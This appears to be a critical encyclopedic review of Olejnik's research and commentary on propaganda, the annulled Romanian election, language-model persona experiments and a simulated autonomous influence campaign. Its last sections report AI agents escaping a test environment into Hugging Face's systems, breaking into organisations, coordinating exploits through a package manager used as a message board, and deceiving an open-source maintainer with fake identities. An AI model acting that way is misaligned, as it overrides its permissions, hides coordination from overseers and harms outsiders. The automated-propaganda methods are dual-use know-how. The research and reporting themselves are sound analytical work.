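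*Philosophy of Cybersecurity*, the English edition of Olejnik's book with Kurasinski, has eight chapters. After an introduction and a chapter on common threats, it covers the ordinary user, health care, critical infrastructure, the state and cyberwar, and ends with a short conclusion. The middle chapters deal with the same sectors as the ICRC report. Olejnik says the book includes realistic scenarios in which a cyber operation destroys equipment, kills people or starts a war, and a ladder showing how a conflict could escalate. The book also argues that cyberspace is not a "gray zone" without rules, which is a firmer view of the law than Olejnik's later remark about technology outpacing it.

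The publisher prints praise for the book from Schneier, Tim Stevens of King's College London and others. Olejnik calls them reviewers, but publishers choose such endorsements to sell books, so the praise is weak evidence of the book's quality. Stevens describes the book as a primer for a general audience, which matches Olejnik's stated aim.

*Propaganda: From Disinformation and Influence to Operations and Information Warfare* (CRC Press, 2024) takes a similarly broad approach to persuasion, focusing on how digital technology and AI have changed the way states and other groups make and spread propaganda. King's College London advertised Olejnik's talk on the book as presenting a framework for analysing propaganda's dynamics and risks. In a conference talk the same year, *AI and Technology Powered Propaganda and Disinformation Operations*, he proposed classifying threats by systematically examining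 the content of influence campaigns. He also examined a campaign around Romania's election that November.

### The annulled Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had polled under 5% days earlier, according to IIEA's *Romania's 2024–2025 Presidential Election Crisis and Its Aftermath*. The Constitutional Court declined to annul the result on 2 December but annulled it on 6 December, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024). Between the two rulings, the authorities released intelligence documents alleging a covert online campaign for Georgescu.

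*Romanian elections* (Olejnik, 2024) reconstructs the campaign from those documents. Early TikTok posts praised leadership, renewal and national pride without mentioning Georgescu, and later ones named him more openly. Olejnik calls this "subliminal", though viewers could see the posts and only their purpose was hidden. Agencies paid influencers and told them which themes and hashtags to use, while some people shared the prepared material unknowingly. More than 25,000 TikTok accounts became active about two weeks before the vote, including 797 that dated back to 2016. Each account had its own IP address, which made the network harder to detect, and the organisers coordinated it on Telegram and Discord.

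He then compared this version of events with other evidence. TikTok reported removing orders of magnitude fewer accounts than the documents described. Olejnik could not explain the gap, but suggested that the company and the security services might have classified accounts differently. The contradiction over money was clearer, since Georgescu had declared no campaign spending but the documents identified a Romanian citizen who had paid for his promotion on TikTok.

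None of this showed how many votes the campaign had changed. Nearly half of Romanians use TikTok, so it could have reached a large audience, but Olejnik warned against attributing a whole election result to it. He was less careful near the start of the article, where he called the campaign so "impactful" that the court had annulled the vote, although the annulment does not measure how voters responded.

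*Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), called the case proof of Russia's ability and willingness to interfere in Western democracies. The evidence Olejnik reviewed supports the narrower conclusion that there was a coordinated campaign with undeclared funding. It is less informative about whether Russia directed the campaign or whether the campaign decided the result.

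Olejnik also questioned the court's decision to cancel the vote. In the passage he quoted, the court referred to manipulated voters, the opaque use of digital technology and AI, and undeclared funding, but did not clearly explain why these justified cancellation. He feared that later courts could cite "disinformation" or "AI use" just as vaguely to overturn elections and override citizens' choices.

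## Experiments and commentary on AI

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small language models could write political comments in a consistent voice, and grade them, without human involvement. He defines "small" as up to 30 billion parameters, a size that runs on a high-end home computer.

### Eight personas and four models

Olejnik wrote eight personas, which are short descriptions of a political stance, style and tone for a model to follow. They ranged from far left to far right, and some combined conflicting traits, such as empathy and sarcasm. He took the topics from 180 threads on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. Whoever starts a thread can mark one comment as the best answer.

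Four models wrote the comments: Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. In every thread, each model wrote two comments as each persona, one replying to the original post and one to the winning comment. The models produced 11,520 comments in total and never refused.

Qwen3 then graded all of them, scoring style, tone and stance from 1 to 5. Olejnik calls the average of the three scores "persona fidelity". He also counted the extreme comments from the four far-left and far-right personas. A comment counted as extreme if Qwen3 rated it as politically intense and found typical cues in it, such as nationalist or anti-capitalist language.

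| Model | Fidelity, reply to post | Fidelity, reply to counter-argument | Extreme, reply to post | Extreme, reply to counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4.39 | 4.34 | 63.5% | 85.4% |
| Gemini Nano | 4.20 | 4.21 | 49.4% | 76.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.13 | 4.14 | 43.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 | 4.07 | 4.05 | 42.4% | 69.2% |

Fidelity hardly changed between the two kinds of reply, but extreme comments became much more common when the models had a counter-argument to answer. Olejnik describes engagement as a "stressor". A simpler explanation is that the models followed their instructions more fully rather than becoming radical on their own. He had told these personas to be far left or far right, and a rebuttal gave them something to argue against.

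Olejnik also concludes that the persona matters more than the model. The differences between personas were large. When Qwen3 answered counter-arguments as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona, 96% of its comments were extreme, compared with 37% for an empathetic, analytical one. His evidence that the choice of model matters little is weaker. His statistical test compared only eight persona averages per model, and only four for extremity, so it could not distinguish even the gap between Gemma's 63.5% and Qwen3's 42.4% from chance. The test also treated variation between personas as noise, although all the models used the same eight. Comparing the models persona by persona could have revealed smaller differences.

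Qwen3 wrote a quarter of the comments it graded and gave them lower fidelity scores than those of the other three models, so it didn't obviously favour its own work. A bigger problem is that no person checked the grades. When Olejnik repeated the grading with Qwen3's randomness turned off, the scores changed by at most 0.06 points, but consistent grades can still be wrong. Nor did anyone read the comments to see whether they were persuasive, and Olejnik relies on other researchers' experiments for that.

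The study's most useful result is probably that the models never refused, since a refusal is easy for a model judge to recognise. This supports Olejnik's main policy conclusion that restricting access to particular models will not stop propagandists who can download another one. He wants defenders to focus on detecting campaigns, tracing who runs them and disrupting their fake accounts and other infrastructure.

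Olejnik suggests that AI personas may be detectable because they are too consistent from one conversation to the next, but this method needs more evidence. He did not measure how consistent people are, and a committed activist may also repeat the same views in the same tone for years. Each comment in the study was a single reply, so the results can't show whether a persona stays consistent over time. Olejnik writes that extreme personas were more consistent than moderate ones, but the ideology scores of one far-left and one far-right persona varied the most.

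### A campaign on a simulated platform

A year later Olejnik moved from single comments to whole campaigns. For *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), he and six co-authors from research institutes in Germany, Norway and South Korea built a simulated social network on which language models played both the public and the propagandists.

The main experiments had 10,000 simulated users. In the campaign runs, the researchers added 1,000 AI operators with public accounts and an AI manager that guided them privately. Each campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to assessing the results. One campaign was meant to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another was meant to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same users but no operators or manager.

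Each user had a score from 0 to 10 for each belief. When a user encountered a post, a language model rated its relevance and persuasiveness, and a fixed rule determined whether the score changed. Any change was the product of the post's persuasiveness, its direction, the model's confidence, the user's trust in the source, a weight for that user, a weight that shrank when the user saw the same post again, and an update rate that the researchers set for each belief.

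They measured the campaign's effect as "directional lift", the change in the average score with the campaign minus the change without it. The lift is positive when this difference is in the direction the campaign intended. In a hypothetical example, if trust in Russia rose by 0.20 points with the campaign and 0.07 without it, the lift would be 0.13.

The actual lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for the fall in trust in public institutions. All three effects were statistically significant, so the simulator reliably moved in the intended direction. Their size is weak evidence about people because it depends on the update rule, and doubling the update rate would roughly double the movement.

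The operators reached about half of the users in both campaigns, but trust in institutions moved further because seeing a post changed it more often. About 90% of the encounters that the simulator processed changed a user's trust in institutions, compared with about a third for Russia and 29% for insects. By the end, 43% of the users' own measured posts were about public institutions, but the study did not track this in the runs without a campaign, so it can't show how many of those posts the operators caused.

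The comparison also doesn't show how much coordination contributed, because the campaign runs had 1,000 extra accounts pushing one side and the matched runs had none. A third set of runs, with 1,000 one-sided accounts but no manager, would have shown whether planning added anything to the effect of the extra accounts. The simulated platform also had no moderation or counter-campaigns, which the researchers list as future work.

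In his blog post *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik describes the same experiments more boldly. "Autonomous" is fair in a limited sense, since people set the aim and the boundaries and the AI chose the individual actions. "Information operation" is a stretch, because there was no population whose beliefs could change. Olejnik explains at the start of the post that everything happened in a simulation, but then writes that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". He and his co-authors describe their findings better in the paper, where they write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness".

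The post also says the results of larger runs, with up to 100,000 users, were "consistent with the smaller runs". The paper uses that scale only to show that the system can run, and reports no change in beliefs for it.

Olejnik describes IO Factory as combining his 2025 study with *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science* about groups of AI agents that pose as independent people. Three of his IO Factory co-authors, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and Jonas Kunst, also co-wrote the *Science* article, but Olejnik did not.

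### Which models propagandists use

In both experiments the researchers ran the models themselves, and Olejnik expects serious propagandists to do the same. In the 2025 paper he argued that covert operations "cannot reliably rely on third-party infrastructure", because the company hosting a model could discover the campaign or cut it off. He added that no confirmed state actor had been seen using a hosted model for a significant operation.

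OpenAI's findings from October 2026 count against this as a description of how propagandists behave. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators set up a fake research centre to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of them. The Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on access from Russia.

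However, OpenAI found these operators and banned their accounts, which supports Olejnik's warning about the risk. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, so they were describing their own campaign to an American company. Operators who use local models don't appear in OpenAI's reports, so these cases don't show how common such operators are.

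The two operations were also far from being automated propaganda factories. People in Latin America, apparently unaware of who employed them, produced much of the Russian centre's published research. OpenAI, as quoted by Antoniuk, said both operations looked much like older ones, with AI only making "some of the workflows easier".

Better evidence for Olejnik's prediction comes from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that publishes through websites imitating news outlets. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,646 of its French articles from 84 sites and found traces of the instructions given to the AI in text published on 50 of them. One article included the model's ten-point checklist confirming that the text condemned President Macron and portrayed Vladimir Putin positively.

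To identify the model, the researchers had several candidate models rewrite the articles. The method assumes that language models change AI-written text less than human writing, and the amount of change can hint at which model family wrote it. The results supported an earlier attribution to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models and pointed to models from the French company Mistral. This fits Olejnik's expectation that propagandists would choose open models, but it doesn't show that they ran the models on their own machines, because companies offer Llama 3 as a hosted service.

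The operators gave the operation away by failing to delete the instructions, rather than through the overly consistent personas that Olejnik's detection idea would suggest. They also reused so much text that about 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, four times the share in a comparison set from the mainstream press.

### Two views of disinformation

Olejnik has warned against overstating what propaganda achieves. *Exaggerated claims of disinformation efficiency considered harmful* discusses Doppelganger, a Russian project that produced more than 700 fake websites between November 2023 and August 2024. Media exposure, including 163 stories, made it look more important than it was, and he quotes the argument that such publicity helps propagandists get more funding. He concludes that most disinformation is insignificant, and he mocks the debunking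 of accounts with three followers.

Olejnik is far more alarmed in his later essay, *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, which begins by predicting that AI "will soon exert unprecedented influence over human beliefs". He bases this on other researchers' experiments around the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which short conversations with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The number of factual-sounding claims explained 44% of the persuasive effect, while tailoring messages to individuals added little. Olejnik combines these findings with his own work on personas and foresees cheap campaigns that run continuously and might decide elections.

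The two positions are compatible, since a chatbot may well persuade someone who is already talking to it even if a website without readers persuades nobody. But a campaign has to get people to talk to the chatbot first, and in the experiments the researchers arranged those conversations. The essay doesn't address this problem of reach, which was the point of the earlier post. By the earlier post's standard, a prediction that "societies may be in big trouble, soon" needs evidence from a real campaign.

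The October 2026 cases fit the earlier warning better. The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. AI made writing easier, but the operators still needed outlets that already had large audiences. One outlet that ran their planted articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

### Privacy, regulation and AI agents

Olejnik worries that the features that make hosted models risky for propagandists also make them risky for ordinary users. *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* points out that people type passwords, medical details and business secrets into chatbots and can't see who handles them afterwards. A small provider may pass a prompt through several other services. Companies often promise not to train on users' data, but outsiders can hardly verify this and the terms can change.

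He recommends running models locally, though he admits that this takes a powerful computer and some skill and is not yet practical for most people. The recommendation follows from his argument, but he overstates the protection when he writes that no third party can then access the data. An intruder can still break into a personal computer. He also says that the GDPR and the EU's AI Act offer little protection, but he does not examine a case in which either failed.

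He is more confident in the AI Act when it comes to bots. Meta had suggested filling its platforms with AI accounts that have their own profiles and post like people. *Filling social media with indistinguishable AI-bots is illegal with EU AI Act* argues that Article 50 prohibits this unless the accounts are labelled. Article 50 requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. This reading is plausible, but Olejnik calls Meta's plan vague, and only unlabelled bots would be illegal. The rule would also do little against covert campaigns because, as he notes in his 2025 paper, hostile actors are unlikely to comply with it.

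Much of his recent commentary on AI appears in TechLetters, a newsletter in which he summarises other people's reports and adds short remarks. *Agentic AI is just IT, but messier*, from May 2026, closely follows guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, although its headline sounds like a personal thesis. The agency tells organisations to handle AI agents, which are models that carry out actions with tools or accounts, within their existing security practices.

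In the same issue, he discusses a possible hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents. He describes "the underrated risk" as a third party using AI to fake an attack by a state. This continues a concern from his Red Cross work, where the experts feared that governments would misread an intrusion and retaliate.

In August 2026 the newsletter covered agents that had acted without permission. TechLetters' *Anthropic and OpenAI release rogue AI agents* summarises an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's timeline, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and spent four and a half days inside the company's systems, taking about 17,600 actions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, also saw the incident as a reason for companies to rethink how they secure agents.

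In the same issue, Olejnik reports that Anthropic's agents broke into three real organisations during hacking exercises. His headline suggests that the companies let the agents loose, but he blames the Anthropic case on a badly configured test environment that was connected to the internet. He also relays that Hugging Face could not get help from American AI labs and used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to deal with the intrusion. This is a practical argument for local models that he had not made in his privacy post.

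A later TechLetters issue, *AI agents coordinate hacking*, cites a *Wired* report that several OpenAI agents worked together, using an internal package manager as a message board to share exploits and divide up tasks. It also covers a separate set of 122 test runs. Agents took unauthorised action online in 10 of them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

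The testers had switched on internet access, disabled the safety filters and left out live monitoring, so in Olejnik's view the tests "literally kind of invited the agents to do this". He is right that this was not an escape, but the missing safeguards explain only why nothing stopped the agent, not why it deceived a stranger to finish its task.
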